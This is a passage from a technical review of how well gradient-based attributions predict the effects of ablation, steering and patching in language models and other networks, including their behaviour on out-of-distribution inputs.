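| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient usually had the right sign even in the Gemma models, where it was much less accurate about the size of the effect.

The probe predicted the right sign less than half the time because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts no change when a feature is inactive there. A separate analysis compared the average effects that the probe and the gradient predicted for each feature. When neither prediction was negligible, the signs agreed in 217 of 331 cases (66%). Although this compares the probe with the gradient's estimate rather than the measured effect, it suggests that the table exaggerates how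 often the probe gets the direction backwards.

One prompt illustrates how a feature's importance score can be a poor guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the importance test ranked first raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 in standardised log-probability, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

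### Larger steering steps

To test steering, Guo and colleagues moved the final prompt token's activation by the same amount in both directions along a feature and computed

(F(h + εd) − F(h − εd)) / 2ε

For a very small ε, this is close to the gradient by definition. The first ε tested was a quarter of a standard deviation of the natural variation along the feature's direction. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs. But the typical change in the answer's probability was below 0.1%, so this result mainly confirms that the gradient is correct for tiny changes.

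Larger steps are a harder test. The first two result columns below cover features from the importance test and features with the steepest probe slopes. The last column shows how often the gradient correctly identified the most influential of the features that the importance test had chosen for a task:

| Steering step | Correct signs, importance test | Correct signs, steepest slopes | Most influential feature identified |
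|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 753 of 756 | 380 of 380 | 27 of 28 |
| 5 standard deviations | 739 of 756 | 380 of 380 | 19 of 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 712 of 756 | 379 of 380 | 17 of 28 |
| The feature's largest observed strength | 95–98% | 93–98% | 16 of 28 |

The gradient's sign was therefore more robust than its ranking of features. When the step was five times a feature's largest observed strength, the gradient's top-ranked feature was the most influential one in only 5 of 28 comparisons, while random choice would average 3.3. At this step size, the measured response for most of the features from the importance test differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size. Steps this large also often changed the model's preferred answer.

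Subtracting the results of two opposite steps hides one kind of sign error. Consider the score a − a² from the previous section, starting at a = 0 with a step of 2. Steering up changes the score by −2 and steering down by −6. The formula gives (−2 + 6)/4 = +1, which equals the gradient, even though steering up lowered the score. The curvature term can reverse the effect of a step in one direction, but the subtraction cancels it. The steering figures may therefore overstate how often a user who steers in only one direction would see the predicted change. The ablation test avoids this problem because it moves each activation only towards zero.

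For the features with the steepest slopes, the typical probe slope was about 130 to 400 times the measured response to a small steering step. The slope and the gradient had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. Sampling noise could explain some of these disagreements, but the signs were still opposite in 22 of the 80 cases where both the slope and the gradient were statistically distinguishable from zero.

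### Averaged attributions from a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed studied 116 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the features at the last token whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They explained the probes' outputs using SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input that measures each feature relative to its average strength. They averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences.

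They then steered each feature at the last token by about half its usual strength. Instead of measuring the probe's output, they measured GPT-2's own preference between two words, the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects:

| Score | Sizes only | With signs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
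| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural probe, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The signed attributions were nearly useless, but the linear probe's raw weights had a correlation of 0.41. Those weights are the probe's gradient, so the gradient contained some information about direction that the averaged attributions lost.

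The formula for the linear probe explains the loss. All three methods give the same averaged score,

wⱼ × (average strength in the test sentences − average strength in the baseline sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight for feature j. The test and baseline sentences are separate random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero and can have either sign by chance. For example, if a feature has a weight of +2 and its average strength is 0.50 in the baseline sentences and 0.49 in the test sentences, its score is −0.02. An average of 0.51 in the test sentences would have made the score +0.02. A signed correlation near zero is therefore what we should expect here, even if every weight had the correct sign.

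Xie and Al-Moubayed also ablated features in 100 individual sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own attributions. Among features active in the sentence, the average signed correlation was +0.14 for the linear probe and +0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 when they used the averaged attributions. Per-sentence attributions improved the correlation in about nine sentences out of ten, but the correlations remained weak.

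The negative correlations do not show that averaging systematically reverses signs, because the same averaged scores were used for every sentence and a chance mismatch could recur in all of them. Averaging did less harm when sign was ignored, and among active features the averaged scores predicted the sizes of effects at least as well as the per-sentence scores did.

Averaging explains only part of the conflict with Guo and colleagues, who differentiated the same output they later measured. Xie and Al-Moubayed differentiated a probe, which learns which features accompany positive reviews. GPT-2 may not use those features when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". The probe provides observational evidence, and Guo and colleagues' probe also predicted the effects of interventions poorly. The two studies are therefore compatible. A direct comparison would require differentiating GPT-2's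 preference between the two words, which Xie and Al-Moubayed did not do.

#### Inserted and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused a change in sentiment. They either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether attributions ranked features with changed activations above randomly chosen ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

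Per-sentence SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so less predictable effects can't explain the lower score for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, which makes each change hard to detect.

The design of the test may also have contributed. Researchers read the features at the last token, and inserted words were always near the end of the sentence, while deleted words could be much further away. Deleting a word may also deactivate the features it activated, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect. An attribution computed on the shortened sentence would then detect little.

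### Matching the gradient to the intervention

An estimate that uses the gradient of the right output can still have the wrong sign if it is calculated for a different intervention from the one performed. Suppose a connection in a network carries a value of 5, and the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in that value. Removing the connection lowers the output by 5, but replacing its value with an average of 7 raises the output by 2. The gradient is 1 in both cases, but the estimate must multiply it by −5 for removal and by +2 for replacement.

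Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested how much this matters in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, and researchers had trained it to estimate motion from video. In ten trained versions of the model, Dhawan changed each of the 604 adjustable connections between cell types, one at a time, and compared the measured changes in two motion signals with estimates from the gradient.

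| Gradient estimate | Measured intervention | Average rank correlation | Top 20 connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| For removal | Removal | 0.89 | 50% |
| For removal | Replacement with an average current | 0.13 | 49% |
| For replacement | Replacement with an average current | 0.87 | 66% |

The average currents came from other videos, because an average from the same video would have retained information about it. Using the wrong estimate harmed the overall ranking of the effects far more than it harmed the list of important connections. Dhawan does not report sign accuracy.

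Integrated gradients did worse than the simple gradient for replacement, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for the two motion signals, even after Dhawan adapted it to that intervention. One possible reason is that its path changed all 604 connections together, while the experiment changed one at a time. The function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) shows how this can mislead. On a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. But at (1, 1), setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, as the zero gradient there correctly predicts.

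Dhawan also checked whether the methods overlooked inhibitory connections, which reduce activity in the cells they reach. There is no clear sign of a bias against them. Of the important connections that the replacement estimates missed, 44% were inhibitory for integrated gradients and 50% for the simple gradient. Inhibitory connections made up 43% to 46% of all important connections, compared with 38% of connections overall.

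#### Edits during reasoning

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to find which tokens carry the influence of a hint. Their prompts asked a model to judge an ethical dispute, with or without a hint that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small network to add an edit to each token's activation halfway through the model. The edits were meant to mimic the effect of adding or removing the hint on the model's predictions for a fixed response.

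Im and colleagues computed the gradient of the improvement in that resemblance with respect to the edits, averaging it over 16 steps from no edits to full edits. They then set the edit at one token to zero, kept the others, and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones.

The median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlations using only the length of the edit were 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added information beyond the size of the change. Five of the ten edits were chosen for their large scores, which probably raised the correlations by making the edits easier to tell apart. As in the fly model, the path changed all the edits together, while the test removed only one. Im and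 colleagues do not report how often the signs matched.

### Changes to a whole prompt

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured sign accuracy for hints that point a model towards a particular answer. They used problems where Qwen3-32B's written reasoning did not acknowledge the hint, and kept that reasoning fixed. They differentiated the average log-probability of the suggested answer with respect to activations at layer 54 of 64. They then took the difference the hint made to those activations, isolated the part orthogonal to the difference already present at layer 52, and shifted the activations by doses of that part.

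The gradient predicted the direction of the effect for 73 of 82 problems, or 89%. Hu and colleagues had planned to test whether the patch would make the suggested answer more likely on average, and that test failed. Both results can hold because positive and negative effects cancel in an average. But they chose to analyse the signs only after completing the experiment, so the 89% needs confirmation on new problems.

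Predicting the effect of a patch also differs from predicting the effect of changing the prompt itself. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues used reworded versions of logic questions. They differentiated the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor. They then replaced the final prompt token's activation at layer 54 with its full value from the reworded question. The table gives average sizes over 601 pairs of questions:

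| Quantity | Average size, in logits |
|---|---|
| Effect of rewording the whole question | 1.15 |
| Effect of the patch | 0.90 |
| Error of the gradient in predicting the patch | 0.18 |
| Error of integrated gradients in predicting the patch | 0.13 |
| Difference between the patch and the full rewording | 0.39 |

Integrating along a path reduced the error in predicting the patch's effect by about a quarter. But even a perfect prediction of that effect would differ from the effect of the full rewording by 0.39 on average, because rewording a question also changes the activations at other tokens.

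An estimate made at layer 32, halfway through the model, did worse. Hu and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the full difference in the final token's activation to predict which rewordings would make a correct answer wrong. The estimate almost never predicted a change of answer, although about 8% of the rewordings caused one. It also ranked the rewordings by risk less accurately than the model's confidence in its original answer did, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.87, where 0.5 is chance.

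## Gradients and attributions on shifted inputs

Once a model is in use, people give it inputs unlike its training data, such as longer texts or photographs of objects it never learned. A strange attribution on such an input may misdescribe the model, or it may correctly describe a model that is behaving badly.

Suppose a network learned to forecast ice-cream sales from days between 10 and 30 °C, when sales rose by 2 units per degree. At 40 °C it continues the same line, so its gradient is still +2, although real sales fall in such heat because people stay indoors. The gradient correctly describes how the forecast changes with temperature, even though the forecast is wrong about sales. Suppose a second network's forecast rises until 41 °C and then drops so steeply that it is lower at 45 °C than at 40 °C. Anyone who uses its positive gradient at 40 °C to predict how five more degrees would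 change the model's forecast will get the sign wrong.

We can distinguish these failures with two measurements. The first tests the explanation and needs no labels. We change the feature by a stated amount, rerun the model and compare the change in output with the change the attribution predicted. The second tests the model by comparing its response with the true effect, which requires new data, an experiment or known equations, as in the Lorenz study. To attribute errors to the shift, we also need results on familiar inputs as a control. If an attribution gets 70% of signs right on unfamiliar inputs, that is evidence that the shift reduced its accuracy only if it does better on familiar ones.

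### Abnormal gradients as a detector

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used gradients in *GAIA* to detect images that belong to none of the classes a network was trained on. They differentiated class scores with respect to activations inside convolutional networks and found that many of these gradients are exactly zero for images from the training classes, but far fewer are for other images. The average gradient of each channel, which Grad-CAM uses as a weight, is also noisier for these other images and has more extreme values.

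Each abnormality is the basis for a detector. GAIA-Z finds the share of non-zero gradients in every channel, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared shares. It marks an image as unfamiliar if the result is high. GAIA-A does much the same with the sizes of the channel averages, using gradients from all the classes. Neither method needs extra training or examples of unfamiliar images.

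The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better.

| Network's training data | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet34) | 3.3% | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet34) | 29.1% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet (BiT-S) | 52.9% | 37.4% | 32.2% |

The large gains were therefore on small images, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their method did worse on vision transformers. Even on small images, GAIA-Z could do worse than a simple threshold on the network's confidence. With another network trained on CIFAR-100, it wrongly accepted 87% of TinyImageNet images, compared with 77% for the threshold. *GradPCA* (2025) places GAIA among detectors that do not model the familiar data explicitly and instead assume that unfamiliar inputs trigger distinct or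 unstable responses.

Chen and colleagues describe explanations of unfamiliar images as messy and unreliable. They argue that a feature whose derivative is always zero should get no importance, so a flood of non-zero gradients clutters the map. But a cluttered map can be accurate. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1)

and suppose x₂ stays below 1 throughout the training data. At the familiar input (1, 0.5), the gradient is (1, 0). At the unfamiliar input (1, 3), it is (1, 1). The extra non-zero entry is the kind of abnormality that GAIA-Z detects, and it is correct, because resetting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 3 to 1.

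GAIA-Z also ignores signs, so its success as a detector is no evidence about whether the signs are right.

### Ordinary-looking maps from the wrong network

A person looking at a heat map may notice nothing unusual when the input differs from the training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared heat maps for FashionMNIST pictures of clothes from a network trained on such pictures with those from networks trained on other data. The table shows the comparison with a network trained only on handwritten digits. Visual similarity is a standard image measure on which 1 means identical.

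| Method | Visual similarity | Rank correlation of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

With both the raw gradient and integrated gradients, the two networks' maps looked fairly similar, although their rankings of the pixels were unrelated. Both maps could be correct, since the networks compute different functions and their attributions should differ. But the visual similarity shows that a plausible outline of a shirt is poor evidence that a network has learned about shirts.

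Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. In one condition, the dogs were of breeds not in the classifier's training data. Participants saw the classifier's predictions along with attribution maps from the raw gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They tended to reject the classifier because its labels were wrong rather than because of the maps. Most people can recognise a wrong label on a dog, and Adebayo and colleagues note that users might behave differently in a task outside their expertise.

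### Faithfulness scores outside the training domain

Removal tests seem to offer a more direct check, since they measure how the model responds. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text. They trained the language model BERT on six collections of reviews and tested each trained model on its own collection and two others. One of their measures was a normalised form of comprehensiveness:

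(p(full text) − p(text without the top words)) / (p(full text) − p(blank text))

Here p is the probability of the original prediction, and negative differences count as zero. They computed the score for several numbers of removed words and averaged the results. A higher score is better. SST contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses.

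| Trained on | Tested on | Random ranking | Integrated gradients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| IMDB | SST | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In every case shown, integrated gradients scored higher on out-of-domain text than on in-domain text, but so did the random ranking. Across all 12 out-of-domain tests, integrated gradients scored higher than in-domain in eight, but its lead over the random ranking was larger in only three and smaller in six. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend trusting a method only if it beats a random ranking on the same data. One method, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, did so consistently.

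Scores may rise on unfamiliar texts partly because the model is less confident, which makes the denominator smaller. Suppose removing the top words from a familiar text lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, and blanking the text lowers it to 0.48. The score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. On an unfamiliar text, the same removal lowers the probability from 0.78 to 0.68, and blanking the text again lowers it to 0.48. The score is then 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, although removing the words had the same effect. A random ranking's score would rise in the same way.

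Later results differ on the direction of the change. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same six collections and found generally higher scores in-domain, except for Yelp. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, tested models on text from a different period than their training data. Faithfulness rose for some attribution methods and fell for others.

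A classifier's confidence also affects tests of image explanations. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) studied methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few image regions. For a bird classifier, one existing method's insertion score fell from 0.73 on familiar photographs to 0.52 on a different bird collection and 0.31 on pictures without animals. They interpret this as a loss of reliability, but an insertion score averages the probability of the predicted class as regions return to the image. Even a perfect explanation will therefore usually score poorly if the classifier is unsure about the complete image.

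The deletion scores support this doubt. Lower deletion scores are better, and they fell slightly on all the unfamiliar images, from 0.027 to between 0.017 and 0.026. Lower confidence would reduce both scores whether or not the explanations had become worse. Dividing each score by the probability for the complete image would remove part of the problem, and comparing the scores with those of a random ranking would again be useful.

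### When a changed explanation is correct

Other work measures whether explanations stay the same as the data change, but sometimes they should change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions is identical, but the average contributions relative to zero change from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5). Both sets of contributions are correct, and the gradient is (1, 1) throughout.

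*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability score that falls whenever the average attribution changes under a mild shift in the data. If the shift causes a large enough change in which inputs the model relies on, the score would therefore fall even for an attribution method that reports the change correctly. The score can still be useful for detecting such changes.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to photographs. They compared the attribution maps for the original and altered images only when both images got the same predicted class, to try to exclude legitimate changes in the maps. Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods. On ImageNet, its average rank correlation between the two maps was about 0.93, after undoing the paper's rescaling, compared with about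 0.21 for integrated gradients.

Their filter removes an obvious confusion, but a network can reach the same class from different evidence, and a correct map should then change. An accurate map should also turn with a dog that is rotated by 15 degrees, but the benchmark compares the maps pixel by pixel without turning them back. This mismatch affects Grad-CAM's coarse maps less than detailed pixel maps. The filter also left very little data in some conditions, since fewer than 1% of pairs from CIFAR-10 and the COCO photographs kept their predicted class after shifting, brightening or compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that a stable method can consistently highlight irrelevant features.

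Attributions are also hard to interpret when the model changes instead of the input. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) discusses medical image classifiers whose accuracy stays the same after further training while their attribution maps move to different regions. The paper argues that a single attribution method cannot show whether the model's reasons changed or only the method's output did, so it recommends comparing several. Agreement between methods would help, but similar methods can share an error. Measuring how the model's predictions respond to changes in those regions would be stronger evidence.

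Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, made such measurements for a fraud detector. The detector was an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees that has no gradients, so the results apply only indirectly to gradient methods. More than half of its 376 input features changed significantly over time, but their relationship to fraud did not detectably change. The explanations kept nearly the same structure, with the five most important features receiving 18% of the total importance at first and 17% later.

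To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features with typical training values and measured the change in the detector's score. Explanations from the old detector still identified features that mattered to retrained detectors, but consistently did worse than new explanations. The gap did not grow over time. An explanation can therefore go out of date when someone retrains the model, even if its general structure looks stable.

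Explanations that depend on a second trained model can also fail because that model was trained on familiar data. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, learns its dictionary of features from familiar activations. If those activations vary only along (1, 0), the dictionary may have no feature for (0, 1). It would then represent a new activation of (1, 1) as (1, 0) and miss half of what the model is using. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates out the error on shifted inputs that comes from the dictionary and reports that it is a meaningful share of the total. It also tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B on text from other periods and domains and on adversarial text. Because the dictionary's error lies in the explanation, refitting the dictionary could help without any change to the model.

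### Longer sequences and redundant components

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with measured effects on inputs longer than any in training. Small transformers learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers. Ye tested them on lists of eight to eleven, choosing for each network a length at which it got some lists right but made many mistakes.

Each network had 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP layers). Ye ranked them by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when a component's output was replaced with its average. The rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across individual networks. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the average gave similar correlations, 0.73 for reversal and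 0.34 for sorting.

In the sorting networks, gradients tended to overestimate the importance of heads in the second layer and underestimate it for heads in the last. Ye attributes the overestimates to redundancy. Removing one overestimated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The components can apparently compensate for one another, so each looks unimportant when the rest are present.

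Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the damage by the average effect of one component, not by the sum of the effects. About 3.5 heads per network met the definition of overrated. If the joint test removed all of them, their separate effects would add up to a loss of about 11 points, so the actual loss was roughly four times as large, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

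Redundancy explains the small individual effects better than it explains the large gradients. In the earlier example min(x₁ + x₂, 1), the inputs are redundant at (1, 1) but have zero gradients, so ranking them by gradient would not overstate their importance. Ye hypothesizes that every component of a redundant group receives a gradient signal. Layer depth may also contribute, since gradients in the sorting networks were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, whatever the components did.

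These results provide little evidence about signed attributions. The size of a weight gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in a component's weights, whereas attribution patching estimates a signed effect. The results also don't show that longer lists caused the mismatch, because Ye measured gradients and removals only on the longer lists and reports no matching test on lists of three to seven. The correlation for sorting might have been just as low on familiar inputs.

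### Can an attribution predict behaviour far from the data?

Some researchers object that attributions could not support extrapolation even if they were perfectly accurate. An attribution identifies the features that mattered for one input. Knowing them is not enough to predict how the model will treat a very different input, and a developer could perhaps learn as much by running the model on test examples and looking for patterns.

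The mathematics supports the first part of this objection. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a gradient alone does not constrain how a flexible model behaves far from the input where the gradient was computed. Predicting that behavior requires an extra assumption, such as a limit on curvature. If the gradient for a feature is a positive number g and the second derivative never exceeds L in absolute value, raising the feature by d changes the output by at least gd − Ld²/2. The gradient's sign therefore gives the correct direction of change for any increase smaller than 2g/L. With g = 0.5 and L = 2, that means increases below 0.5. A useful value of L is rarely available for deep networks, and a limit measured on familiar inputs may not hold elsewhere.

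An interpretation can still be predictive without such a guarantee. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied many models trained on two tasks, recognising correctly matched brackets and turning English statements into questions. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would follow the nested structure of brackets or sentences on unfamiliar inputs. Interventions suggested that some of these predictive patterns suppressed this behaviour, so they indicated what the model had learned without causing it.

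This is a good answer to the claim that studying a model on familiar data can never help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. It gives weaker support to gradient attributions, because the evidence concerns attention patterns and comes from comparing many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs the researchers could check. Someone with a single model and a single gradient map would first need a similar comparison to learn which features of the map, if any, predict that behaviour.
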